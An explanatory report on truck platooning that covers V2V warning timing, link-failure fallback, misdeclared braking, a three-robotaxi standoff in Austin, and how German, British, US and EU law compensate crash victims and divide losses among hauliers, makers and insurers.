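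The promised 0.2-second response is hard to achieve. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) divides the response to a V2V warning into the time the sender takes to generate a message, the transmission delay and the receiver's reaction. Under the European rules for routine messages, a vehicle that starts braking at 7 metres per second squared may take up to 0.17 seconds to send one, because its speed must first change by 0.5 metres a second and the software then waits for its next check. That can leave as little as 0.03 seconds for transmission and the receiver's reaction. A platoon that relied on routine broadcasts at 12 metres would therefore be badly designed even if every broadcast met the standard. *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (2020) describes a design with separate, faster messages for controlling the trucks.

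### Falling back when the link fails

A follower that loses the link should open the gap. If it decelerates at 1 m/s² while the leader keeps its speed, it reaches the minimum gap for following by radar alone after about 1.2 seconds, because the gap widens while the slowing truck needs less room to stop. An investigator can use that time as a benchmark. If the link failed ten seconds before the crash and the follower was still 12 metres behind, its software or its driver had plenty of time to open the gap and did not.

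If the only message lost was the one that reported the braking, falling back could not have helped, because the follower had no sign of trouble until its radar showed the gap shrinking. Any fault was then in choosing a gap too short to allow for a lost message.

Falling back also requires the other trucks to be notified of the failure. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) describes three vehicles, the middle one of which stops receiving messages. The rear vehicle is not notified and continues platooning in conditions where nobody has shown the platoon to be safe. The paper proposes a scheme that notifies the other vehicles, within one more round of messages, that at least one vehicle has a problem. Without a similar scheme, the fault may lie with the protocol's designer rather than the rear vehicle's owner.

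### A truck that misstates its brakes

Whether a wrong statement about braking is dangerous depends on the truck's place in the line. For a leader, the dangerous error is understating how hard it can brake. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) identifies underestimation as the critical error when software estimates the leader's grip, because it makes the calculated safe gap too short. Suppose the leader declares 7 metres per second squared but brakes at 8. The follower receives the message, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6, as promised. With a gap of 12 metres, it still hits the stopped leader at about 5.5 metres per second.

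A follower does harm by overstating how hard it can brake. If it declares 6 m/s² but manages only 5, the minimum gap with full trust is 18.7 metres instead of 10.5. A truck in the middle is both a leader and a follower, so a single braking figure cannot be cautious in both directions. It should declare its maximum braking for the truck behind and its guaranteed minimum braking for its own gap.

This creates a duty that hauliers don't have when their trucks drive alone. Fitting better tyres is normally commendable, but in a platoon it makes a truck more dangerous to follow unless the haulier also updates the declared maximum.

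The published rules barely deal with the vehicle that sends the information. GlobalAutoRegs shows that the UN working group still listed "connectivity considerations" among the topics the first version did not address. The EU text requires the follower to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it actually can, whatever braking performance the leader declared. A fully automated follower that relied on a wrong figure would therefore fail the requirement, even though the mistake began elsewhere. The rule is sensible for protecting the public, but it does not reliably show who was careless.

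The sender's fault has to be judged under the ordinary duty of care. It would be careless to measure a truck's braking once, when it was new and empty, and broadcast that figure for years. If the haulier tested regularly and the declared range was reasonable for the load and road, an unexpected result on one patch of dry tarmac is probably nobody's fault. The follower's manufacturer should have allowed some margin for it.

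### Agreements, instructions and industry standards

Industry standards help investigators most when they define what a message commits its sender to. Häfner and colleagues list SAE J3186, an American standard for explicitly negotiating manoeuvres, and ETSI's TS 103 561, a European one for sharing planned and desired paths, which was still in preparation in 2023. If a truck's software accepts a request for space under a negotiation protocol and then closes the gap for no good reason, the investigator can judge its conduct against that agreement. If the truck only broadcast a planned path, the other vehicle's software had less basis for relying on that path.

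Instructions shift more of the responsibility to whoever gives them. Under the scheme *CoSafe* (2026) proposes, a roadside unit sends a safer path to each vehicle it flags as unsafe, and the vehicle must follow it. If the vehicle follows that path into a collision, it has done what the scheme requires, so the investigator should first examine the roadside unit, then check whether the vehicle's own sensors showed an obvious danger.

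Verisk found no uniform operating standard for platoons. Some designs would let any suitably equipped truck join, and others only trucks from the same fleet. Verisk asks how a lead truck could assess the maintenance of the trucks behind it. Until a standard covers this, the hauliers' contract has to specify how maintenance is checked, and a haulier that joins strangers' trucks without such a check takes an avoidable risk.

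### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

In October 2026, passers-by filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing one another, unable to pass. Herger posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026). 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) places the scene on a street in Austin, Texas, with cars parked on both sides. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed and advanced several times without clearing the way. The article also reports that the three companies' cars cannot communicate or negotiate with one another. The companies' logs are not public, so the cause remains uncertain.

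Each car may have met the standards that applied to it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that under RSS, cars heading towards each other in one lane share the responsibility for avoiding a collision. They all fulfil it by stopping, but RSS does not specify which of them should then back up. The UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but they address each vehicle separately. The Cybercab's failed attempts to make room suggest that one car acting alone could not always end such a standoff.

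Suppose the Cybercab had hit a cyclist while reversing. An investigator applying ordinary traffic rules would look first at the Cybercab, even though it was the only car reported to have tried to make room. A standard that exposes only the cooperating vehicle to blame gives companies a reason to program their cars to wait.

Automated cars can block one another even when they have the same owner. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* reports that in December 2025 three Waymos blocked a dead-end street, two of them apparently touching, until an employee arrived. Automated cars still need a priority rule that all their software applies in the same way, for example that the car nearest a wide enough space must reverse into it. Cars could follow such a rule without exchanging messages if they all judged the distances alike, and could negotiate briefly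 when they did not. An investigator could also use the rule to judge each car's conduct, since a car that kept edging forward when it should have reversed would have broken it.

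## Compensating the injured person

Suppose two automated trucks from different makers, owned by different hauliers, are driving 12 metres apart on a motorway. The leader slows, and the follower reacts late, swerves and injures a motorist in the next lane who did nothing wrong. She could claim against either haulier, their insurers, either truck maker or the companies that wrote the software. In Germany and Britain she may not need to know which of them made a mistake. In the United States she generally has to prove that somebody was careless or sold a defective product. Under EU product liability law she does not have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove a defect.

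### Germany: the keeper pays

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle must pay for injuries and damage that arise from its operation. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, which for a freight truck normally means the haulier. The motorist has to prove her losses and their connection to the truck's operation, but not a defect or a careless act, so she doesn't need to find out whether a message was late or the brakes were weak.

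German courts can treat a truck as involved in a crash even if it never touched the injured person, as long as the way it was moving influenced the crash. Its mere presence on the road is not enough. The follower's keeper is plainly liable, and the leader's keeper probably is too, because the leader's slowing caused the swerve. The injured person can claim her full loss from either keeper, or directly from either insurer.

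The main defence is force majeure, meaning an outside event so exceptional that nobody could have foreseen or prevented it, even with the utmost care. A deer on the road does not qualify. Neither does a software error, because it comes from the vehicle itself.

An injured person can receive less if she is the keeper of one of the vehicles. When keepers claim against each other, section 17 requires the court to weigh how far each vehicle contributed to the crash. Even a blameless keeper may lose a share of her compensation for the ordinary danger of running a car. If a court set that share at 20 per cent, she would lose €40,000 of a €200,000 claim. She avoids the deduction if she shows that even an exceptionally careful driver could not have avoided the crash. The deduction does not apply to a passenger who is not the car's keeper.

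Keeper liability is also capped at €5 million for deaths and injuries from one event, or €10 million if the damage resulted from the use of an automated driving function at level 3 or above. The lower cap applies to a platoon whose drivers must supervise. Injured people have to prove fault to recover more. At level 3 and above, section 63a also requires the keeper to arrange the release of stored data on whether the driver or the system was in control, if a claimant needs them.

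The German government is extending this model. A bill that went to a vote in July 2026 would introduce keeper liability for e-scooters, to make it easier for people injured by them to claim compensation (Hausding, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*, 2026). In October the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, was planning to introduce new liability rules for road accidents and double the minimum cover for motor insurance, according to dpa-AFX's *Verkehrsunfälle* (2026).

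### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. The motorist does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, though her damages fall if she was partly to blame. The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, so the follower's insurer has to pay her even if the crash began with a false message from the leader.

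The insurer can't refuse her claim because the haulier altered the software or skipped a safety-critical update. It may exclude the insured person's own injuries for those reasons, and it may be able to recover from the haulier what it paid her.

The Act does not define "caused", so if the leader braked properly for a deer, its insurer could argue that the truck was involved in the crash but did not cause it. That would hardly matter to the motorist, because the follower's insurer owes her the full amount.

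A bigger problem is that the Act applies only to vehicles on a government list, and only while nobody needs to control or monitor them. A platoon like HelmUK's, whose drivers had to watch the road, falls outside it. The motorist must then prove negligence or use the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The 1987 Act makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied separately.

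The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list with an authorisation scheme, and the insurer-first rule will cover the vehicles authorised under it. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. In June 2025 it brought permits for small passenger pilots forward to spring 2026 and set a target of the second half of 2027 for the complete Act. On that timetable, the authorisation scheme and the Act's new accident inspectors are still to come.

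### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The inspectors will investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their task under the 2024 Act is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. They will have powers to enter premises, examine and remove evidence, and require people to give information.

Those powers would be especially useful after a platoon crash because an inspector could obtain both makers' logs, which neither would willingly give the other. An engineer may also explain an awkward design choice more freely to someone who is not deciding who pays.

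US federal law similarly keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties may use the investigators' factual reports. A no-blame inquiry can therefore help a claimant understand the crash, but it does not prove her case. In Britain the insurer's duty to pay does not depend on the inspectors' findings, so a claimant there need not wait for them.

### United States: proving fault or a defect

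No federal law makes an American haulier or its insurer pay regardless of fault. About a dozen states require motorists to carry insurance that covers their own medical bills whoever caused the crash, but the sums are often small, and an injured motorist has to sue for the rest.

One route is negligence. A haulier that sent out a truck with worn brakes, or a driver who ignored a warning, may have failed to take reasonable care. The other is product liability, which recognises three kinds of defect:

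- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly assembled brake.
- A design defect affects every unit. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

Software that handles a low-priority message before an urgent one would normally count as a design defect, because every truck with that version does the same thing. The motorist will need an expert who can describe a better version and show that it would have prevented the crash. Before trial, her lawyers can demand logs, test results, internal emails and sometimes source code from the defendants, and can also require documents from companies she has not sued. But the expense may be out of proportion to a modest injury.

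Even after she proves her case, the amount she collects can depend on the state. Suppose her loss is $2 million, made up of $1.8 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $200,000 for pain and suffering. A jury divides the fault between a software company, which is bankrupt, and a solvent haulier. This is what the haulier has to pay:

| State | Rule for a defendant that shares the fault | Haulier 40% at fault | Haulier 60% at fault |
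|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Liable for everything | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| California | Liable for all economic loss, but only its share of the rest | $1.88m | $1.92m |
| Texas | Liable for everything if more than 50% at fault | $0.80m | $2.00m |
| Ohio | Liable for all economic loss if more than 50% at fault | $0.80m | $1.92m |
| Indiana | Liable only for its own share | $0.80m | $1.20m |

If the haulier were 60 per cent at fault, a crash on the platooning route from Columbus to Indianapolis would cost the motorist $720,000 more just inside Indiana than just inside Ohio. Fault in a platoon case is likely to be spread widely, so there may be no defendant above 50 per cent, the threshold in several states for making one defendant cover what the others cannot pay. The motorist would then bear any unpaid share herself.

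*Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case, shows how such a split works. In August 2025, a federal jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires driver supervision. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla's part of that sum was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict is useful to platoon victims because the jury held a manufacturer partly responsible even though a human was supposed to be watching, but it offers little guidance on disputes in which two manufacturers blame each other.

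Insurance may not cover the shortfall. The federal minimum coverage for a haulier carrying ordinary freight between states is $750,000, far below the loss in this example, and in most states the motorist can't sue the insurer directly.

### The new European directive and where it applies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Claimants can use it alongside national systems such as German keeper liability. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. The original text said after 9 December, which left out products released that day, and a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

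Trucks already on the road therefore stay under the old rules. A major software update could change that, because the directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new, even when the modification is a software update. If a maker adds platooning to an older truck through an update in 2027, the motorist could argue that the new rules apply, but a routine bug fix would not be enough.

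Many governments were late in writing the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, gave this picture:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
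| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished, with the Bundestag passing an act that applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The vote was scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Austria will miss the deadline. Its draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption in the summer and may have finished since.

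Delay in implementing the directive matters because a private person cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the motorist may have a claim against the state itself, but neither is as good as a claim under a national law that implements the directive.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people claiming compensation for harm caused by someone's carelessness in making or using an AI system. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between the carelessness and what the system did. The European Commission withdrew it on 11 February 2025, according to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*. The withdrawal mainly affects claims against hauliers. The product directive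 covers makers and sellers, but not a haulier that kept platooning after its radio link had dropped six times in a week. A claimant who needs to prove that haulier's fault, for instance because her loss exceeds the German ceiling, can rely only on ordinary national rules.

### Software, services and messages

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it is installed in a truck, sent over the air or accessed through a cloud service, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody developed or supplied it commercially. A truck maker that builds such software into its product is still liable for the result.

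A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. In the example of the faulty update that delayed braking by half a second, if the truck falls under the directive, the motorist could claim against both the software company and the truck maker that authorised its updates.

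Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a false braking message is not itself a defective product. The software that produced the message may be, and so may the truck that relied on it. The directive also covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A cloud service that pairs trucks and coordinates their gaps would probably qualify, provided the truck's maker had authorised or agreed to the connection, which takes more than fitting a radio that can communicate with trucks of other makes.

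Internet access is excluded, but a product that becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails may still be defective. The same reasoning should apply to a truck that stays 12 metres behind another after losing its vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) link.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, with no financial ceiling. It excludes property used only for work, so a courier could not recover the cost of a van used only for deliveries, though the motorist could recover the cost of her family car. Both could claim for a physical injury such as a broken leg. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, which could leave someone hit by an old truck without a product claim.

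### Getting the evidence and proving the defect

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence to be presented clearly, so a truck maker might have to turn a mass of sensor data into a readable account of what the software did. The disclosure duty is a large change in some countries. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that it goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents.

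The duty to disclose evidence falls on the defendant, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. So if the motorist in a platoon crash sues only the follower's maker, she may get the follower's log without the leader's. She has a good reason to sue both makers if she can make a plausible case against each.

Under the European Union's product liability directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The directive's preamble extends a similar presumption to a product that lacks a recorder required by law, so a court could presume that a truck without a mandatory data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) was defective. A missing log of vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages would not have that effect, because no European rule in force appears to require such a log.

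The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A truck that veers into an occupied lane looks similar, though its maker could reply that the truck was avoiding a worse collision. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

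In complex cases, if proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how an AI system works or how its workings make proof difficult. The defendant can contest the difficulty and rebut the resulting presumption. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it.

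This rule works best against one manufacturer. Suppose the evidence shows that one of the two trucks was defective, but each is equally likely to be the defective one. If "likely" means more likely than not, the injured person narrowly fails to meet that standard against either maker. The directive has no special rule for this, so she would have to look to national law. German keeper liability is much safer for her because she doesn't have to show which truck was defective.

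### When several companies are liable

If both truck makers are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the motorist claim full compensation from either one. The same applies to a truck maker and the supplier of a defective component. The companies settle any claims between themselves afterwards, and a contract between them can't reduce what she receives.

A manufacturer also cannot reduce the victim's compensation because someone else contributed to the crash. If a hacker exploited a weakness that made the truck defective, the maker still owes the full amount. Only the victim's own fault, or the fault of someone she is responsible for, can lower it. Compared with Indiana's rule, this shifts the risk of a software company going bankrupt from the victim to the remaining manufacturers.

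### When every vehicle met its specification

The hardest case is one in which both makers tested their trucks, no part broke, and both trucks did what their specifications required. Suppose the leader's software sends an urgent message only when the truck uses its wheel brakes. This time the truck slows with its engine brake, so the software sends no message. The follower's software treats the lack of a message as a sign that the leader is keeping its speed, and waits for radar to show otherwise. The follower reacts too late and swerves into the motorist.

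German keeper liability handles this case well, because section 7 does not require a defect and a conflict between two programs is not force majeure. The hauliers have one argument left if the motorist is the keeper of her own car. Between keepers, section 17 excludes liability for an unavoidable event, unless the event stems from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. The follower's haulier could argue that there was no defect or failure. This argument should fail, because the defence also requires every care that the circumstances demanded, and an exceptionally careful driver would not follow a truck at 12 metres. But no settled line of cases on platoons confirms this.

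In Britain, the injured motorist recovers compensation if the following truck legally counts as an automated vehicle and was driving itself, because it caused the accident at least in part. Whether it met its specification is irrelevant. The motorist's position is much weaker if the following truck's driver was supposed to supervise. A driver who had half a second to react was probably not negligent, and neither haulier may have had any reason to expect the conflict. The motorist would then need to show that a maker was careless in failing to test the trucks together, or that the truck was defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

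The EU directive gives her a good claim against the follower's maker. The test is the safety the public is entitled to expect, so meeting a private specification is not a defence. The court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with the truck, including through a connection. A maker that sells a truck for mixed platoons can expect some lead trucks to slow by engine braking. A warning in the manual to pair only approved trucks would not make an otherwise defective truck safe.

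Her claim against the maker of the lead truck is less certain. The rule on connected products covers how other products affect the one being examined, so it fits a truck that receives messages better than one that sends them. She would have to rely on the general test and argue that the public expects a platoon leader to announce all sharp slowing. The presumptions will not help her much, because the parties agree on what happened and dispute whether it amounts to a defect.

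The manufacturers could try several defences:

| Argument | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| The other truck contributed | Does not reduce the motorist's claim |
| The supplier followed the truck maker's design or instructions | May free the supplier, but the truck maker remains liable |
| The law required this design | Works only if obeying the law caused the defect |
| Nobody could have discovered the conflict | Works only if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed it |

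The last argument looks weak for platoons, because Caltrans has already published its account of the conflict that stopped the FHWA trial, and it does not matter whether the company knew of it. The relevant period also lasts as long as the maker controls the software, so one well-documented crash could end the defence for trucks the maker can still update. Finland will not allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for most products.

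In the United States the motorist may recover nothing. Meeting a specification does not protect a company if the specification was unreasonable, so her best claim is that the follower's design was defective. Her expert could propose the 17.7-metre gap that the corresponding RSS calculation gives for following by radar, and show that it would have prevented the crash. The maker would reply that a longer gap removes much of the benefit of platooning, and a jury could accept either argument.

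The leader's maker has a stronger defence there. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating a harmful combined use of the products. A maker that helped design the joint platooning protocol may fall within the second exception. A maker that only fitted a standard radio probably doesn't, and the argument would then depend on whether the missing message contributed substantially to the harm.

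The California rule from *Summers v. Tice* (1948) does not help the motorist. In that case, two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a man, who could not prove which. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. That rule depends on both hunters having been careless. Here the motorist knows how the crash happened, and her difficulty is that perhaps nobody was careless.

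If no company is liable under the directive, or the liable companies are insolvent, the directive also allows but does not require EU member states to compensate the injured person through a national scheme, preferably without public money. For platoons, a levy on hauliers would put the cost on the businesses that save fuel by driving close together.

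## Dividing the loss among the companies involved

A company that has paid the injured person can usually recover part of the money through a contribution claim against others liable for the same harm. Under German keeper liability and the British insurer-first rule, the injured person does not have to prove what failed. The insurer that paid her has to prove it instead when it seeks contribution, and it may need logs from the company it is claiming against.

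In the two-truck crash, a bug in the radio company's software kept the leader's radio from sending its braking message, and the follower's haulier had put off replacing brakes it knew were worn. If only one of these failures had occurred, the trucks would have stopped safely. Suppose the collision injures a motorist in the next lane, and the follower's insurer pays her €600,000.

### Shares by causation and shares by fault

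Between vehicle keepers, German courts divide a loss mainly by how far each vehicle caused it. Both failures were necessary here, so the but-for test can't distinguish between them. The courts instead consider how much each circumstance increased the likelihood of the harm.

Suppose one braking message in a hundred goes missing and one truck in twenty has brakes this weak. In a stop this hard, driving with weak brakes created a 1 per cent chance of a crash, because a crash also required a lost message. Losing the message created a 5 per cent chance, because most followers would have had better brakes. On these figures the lost message counts five times as much as the brakes, so the leader's haulier would bear €500,000 and the follower's haulier €100,000. A real court would calculate less exactly and would also consider the ordinary danger of each truck and, secondarily, carelessness, which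 would move some of the loss back to the follower's haulier.

Most American states instead divide the loss according to each party's degree of fault. A jury might decide that knowingly running worn brakes was worse than missing a rare bug, and assign 70 per cent to the follower's haulier and 30 per cent to the radio company. The leader's haulier was not careless and would owe nothing. Massachusetts ignores degrees of fault at this stage and divides the loss equally among the liable parties.

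| Method | Leader's haulier | Follower's haulier | Radio company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation, between keepers | €500,000 | €100,000 | Nothing at first |
| Comparative fault | Nothing | €420,000 | €180,000 |
| Equal shares | Nothing | €300,000 | €300,000 |

In the German case, the leader's haulier could then try to recover its €500,000 from the radio company. On the same undisputed facts, the follower's haulier pays more than four times as much under comparative fault as under causation. English courts consider both causation and blame when they set a "just and equitable" contribution. A company that has paid damages normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to claim that contribution.

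Many payers will not pursue a claim against another company because it would cost more than they could recover. If experts and lawyers cost €60,000, a claim for €180,000 is worth pursuing. If the loss were a tenth as large, the insurer could recover only €18,000 and would sensibly drop the claim, so the radio company might never learn of its bug.

Hauliers worry more about paying for other people's mistakes. Wagner, Moran and Lukuc (2017) interviewed six specialists in fields such as trucking, insurance and law for *Regulatory and Legal Review of Automated and Connected Truck Platooning Technology*. One, from the trucking industry, complained that under Minnesota law a company could be 20 per cent negligent and 100 per cent liable. Minnesota had changed that rule in 2003, and a company 20 per cent at fault now normally owes only its share. One exception covers people who act in a common scheme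 or plan, and a claimant's lawyer might argue that a platoon is one. In states that still make one defendant pay everything, a company 20 per cent at fault can claim back the other 80 per cent, but only from companies that have the money.

### Making the leader or the whole platoon pay

Several proposals would replace case-by-case shares with a simpler rule. If nobody could claim the money back afterwards, they would divide the €600,000 as follows:

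| Rule | Leader's haulier | Follower's haulier | Makers, including the radio company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle answers for all | €600,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Platoon counts as one vehicle, with equal shares | €300,000 | €300,000 | Nothing |
| Makers liable as a common enterprise | Nothing | Nothing | €600,000 |
| Makers' compensation fund | Nothing | Nothing | €600,000 |
| Contract making each haulier answer for its own truck | €300,000 | €300,000 | Nothing |
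| Insurers' rule that the rear vehicle pays | Nothing | €600,000 | Nothing |

The argument for holding the lead truck liable is that its driver sets the speed for the whole platoon. Several specialists whom Wagner and colleagues interviewed expected liability to move from the following drivers to the lead driver and the system's makers. A legal expert suggested that the lead driver could buy insurance for the whole platoon and charge each truck that joins.

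If the lead truck's haulier pays for the whole loss, it has good reason to maintain the truck's radio, have it brake smoothly and turn away trucks with poor safety records. But the following truck's haulier loses a reason to replace that truck's brakes, and the lead driver can't inspect them from the cab. A joining fee that rises with a truck's measured stopping distance would restore some of that incentive.

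The fee also has to be affordable. *Truck platooning* (Crawford, 2020) reports a calculation by Wouter Verheyen, a specialist in law and logistics, that a truck in a three-truck platoon would have to travel 223,773 kilometres to recover the €10,000 cost of its equipment. That implies a saving of about 4.5 cents a kilometre, and a higher fee would make joining pointless. Crawford also gives hypothetical fuel savings for a two-truck platoon of 5 per cent for the leader and 15 per cent for the follower. Unless the fees were generous, the rule would put the whole liability on the leader, which saves less fuel than the follower.

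Treating the platoon as one vehicle gives the motorist a single target for her claim, but it does not settle how the companies in the platoon divide the loss. Germany faced the same problem with lorries and trailers. In 2010 its Federal Court of Justice held that the insurers of a tractor unit and its trailer should normally split a loss equally. A 2020 law moved the loss to the tractor unit's side unless the trailer had created a greater danger than the tractor unit alone. That rule is reasonable for a trailer, which mostly goes where the tractor unit pulls it. A following truck has its own engine, brakes and software, so applying the rule to a platoon would relieve the truck's haulier of too much liability.

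Splitting the loss equally weakens each company's reason to take care. Suppose new brakes cost €1,000 and would remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a €600,000 crash, an expected loss of €3,000. A haulier that bears the whole loss will buy them. In a two-truck platoon, its share of the expected loss is €1,500, so it will still buy them. In a four-truck platoon, its share is only €750, which is less than the price of the brakes, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

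In return, members gain a reason to check on one another. Hauliers that platoon together every week may be able to do this, but strangers who meet on a motorway have little chance to. Ge and Zhu describe the same trade-off for what they call collective accountability. Holding a group responsible makes it easy to find someone to penalise, but it also penalises members with no direct link to the failure.

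In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, proposed a way round the weakened incentives. Each side of a collision between automated vehicles would be liable for the whole harm and would pay the damages to the state. In the truck crash, each side would owe €600,000. This matches the but-for test, since repairing either failure would have prevented the entire loss, and it removes the argument over shares. But the motorist would need compensation from another source, such as her own insurance, and both hauliers would have a strong reason to hide a crash that nobody else had seen.

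### Making the manufacturers pay

In consumer protection cases, courts sometimes treat closely linked companies as a "common enterprise" and hold them liable together without working out what each one did. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck, a law professor who once ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed a similar rule for the makers of a driverless car and its components when the car causes harm that nobody can explain. The injured person would not have to prove fault, and the makers would spread the cost through insurance and prices.

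This rule suits a collision between two trucks that each met their specifications. Both truck makers and the radio company would pay for the conflict between their designs, so they would all gain a reason to test their products together. The rule is less suitable for the crash with the worn brakes, because the makers would be paying for a crash that investigators can explain and that a haulier's neglect helped cause.

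The makers might also object to being called an "enterprise". The companies in consumer protection cases often share owners, offices and bank accounts, whereas two truck makers compete, and each would be liable for designs it can't inspect. A small radio company could owe far more than it could afford because of another company's mistake. Limiting the rule to makers that jointly approved a platooning system would address many of these objections, since they would have chosen their partners.

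Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin go further in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), proposing a fund, financed by charges on manufacturers, to compensate people for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. The fund would replace most lawsuits over those injuries once about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated. It would not cover a platoon whose drivers must supervise. If both trucks drove themselves, the fund would pay the motorist without anyone having to determine whether the message or the brakes caused the crash.

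Manufacturers would then pay even for crashes that no court would blame on them. This gives them a reason to look for improvements beyond what reasonable care requires. The scheme suits vehicles whose owners can do little to prevent a crash, but hauliers decide when to replace their trucks' brakes and tyres. Unless manufacturers could recover money from careless hauliers or lock badly maintained trucks out of platooning, hauliers would lose one reason to maintain their trucks.

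If the fund charges by market share, a maker with safe trucks subsidises one with dangerous trucks. If it charges by crash record, somebody has to decide whose record a crash between two makers' trucks belongs on, which brings back the question the fund was meant to avoid. Mark Geistfeld argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that ordinary product liability could work if regulators set testing standards and makers told buyers about the remaining risk. That would preserve each company's incentive to fix its own failures but lead to more lawsuits.

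### Contracts and fixed shares

Hauliers could also agree on how to divide losses before they platoon. A legal expert told Wagner and colleagues that subcontractors on a building site often sign an agreement covering use of the site and the risks, and suggested a similar general contract for trucking companies. Verheyen has called for a model platooning contract in Europe, where most hauliers are small and could find it expensive to negotiate their own. In a survey of European hauliers that Crawford cites, 83 per cent said their top concern was uncertainty about liability for the goods they carry.

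A sensible contract would make each haulier pay for failures on its own truck, and split the loss equally if the crash would not have happened without failures on both. In the example, each haulier would pay €300,000, the leader's because its radio failed and the follower's because its brakes failed. Both would have a reason to maintain their equipment, and the leader's haulier would also have a reason to claim against the radio company. The contract should also oblige both hauliers to keep their message logs and give them to a neutral expert, because the rule works only if someone can show what failed.

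Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the motorist can claim as before. A large fleet might also use its bargaining power to make small partners bear the whole loss. Many American states refuse to enforce clauses in haulage contracts that make one party pay for the other's negligence, and they might also refuse to enforce a one-sided platooning contract. The EU's product liability directive, by contrast, allows a manufacturer to give up, by contract, its right to recover from a small software company whose defective component it built into its product. This may help young companies find customers, but it also gives them less reason to fix their software.

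Insurers have a cheaper method for ordinary collisions. French motor insurers, for example, settle claims between themselves using a table of standard situations that assigns each driver none, half or all of the responsibility. For platoons, insurers could agree that the rear vehicle's insurer always pays, or that the two insurers split every loss equally. If each insurer covers a similar mix of leaders and followers, the errors should roughly cancel out over many crashes, and the insurers would save the €60,000 spent on experts and lawyers each time.

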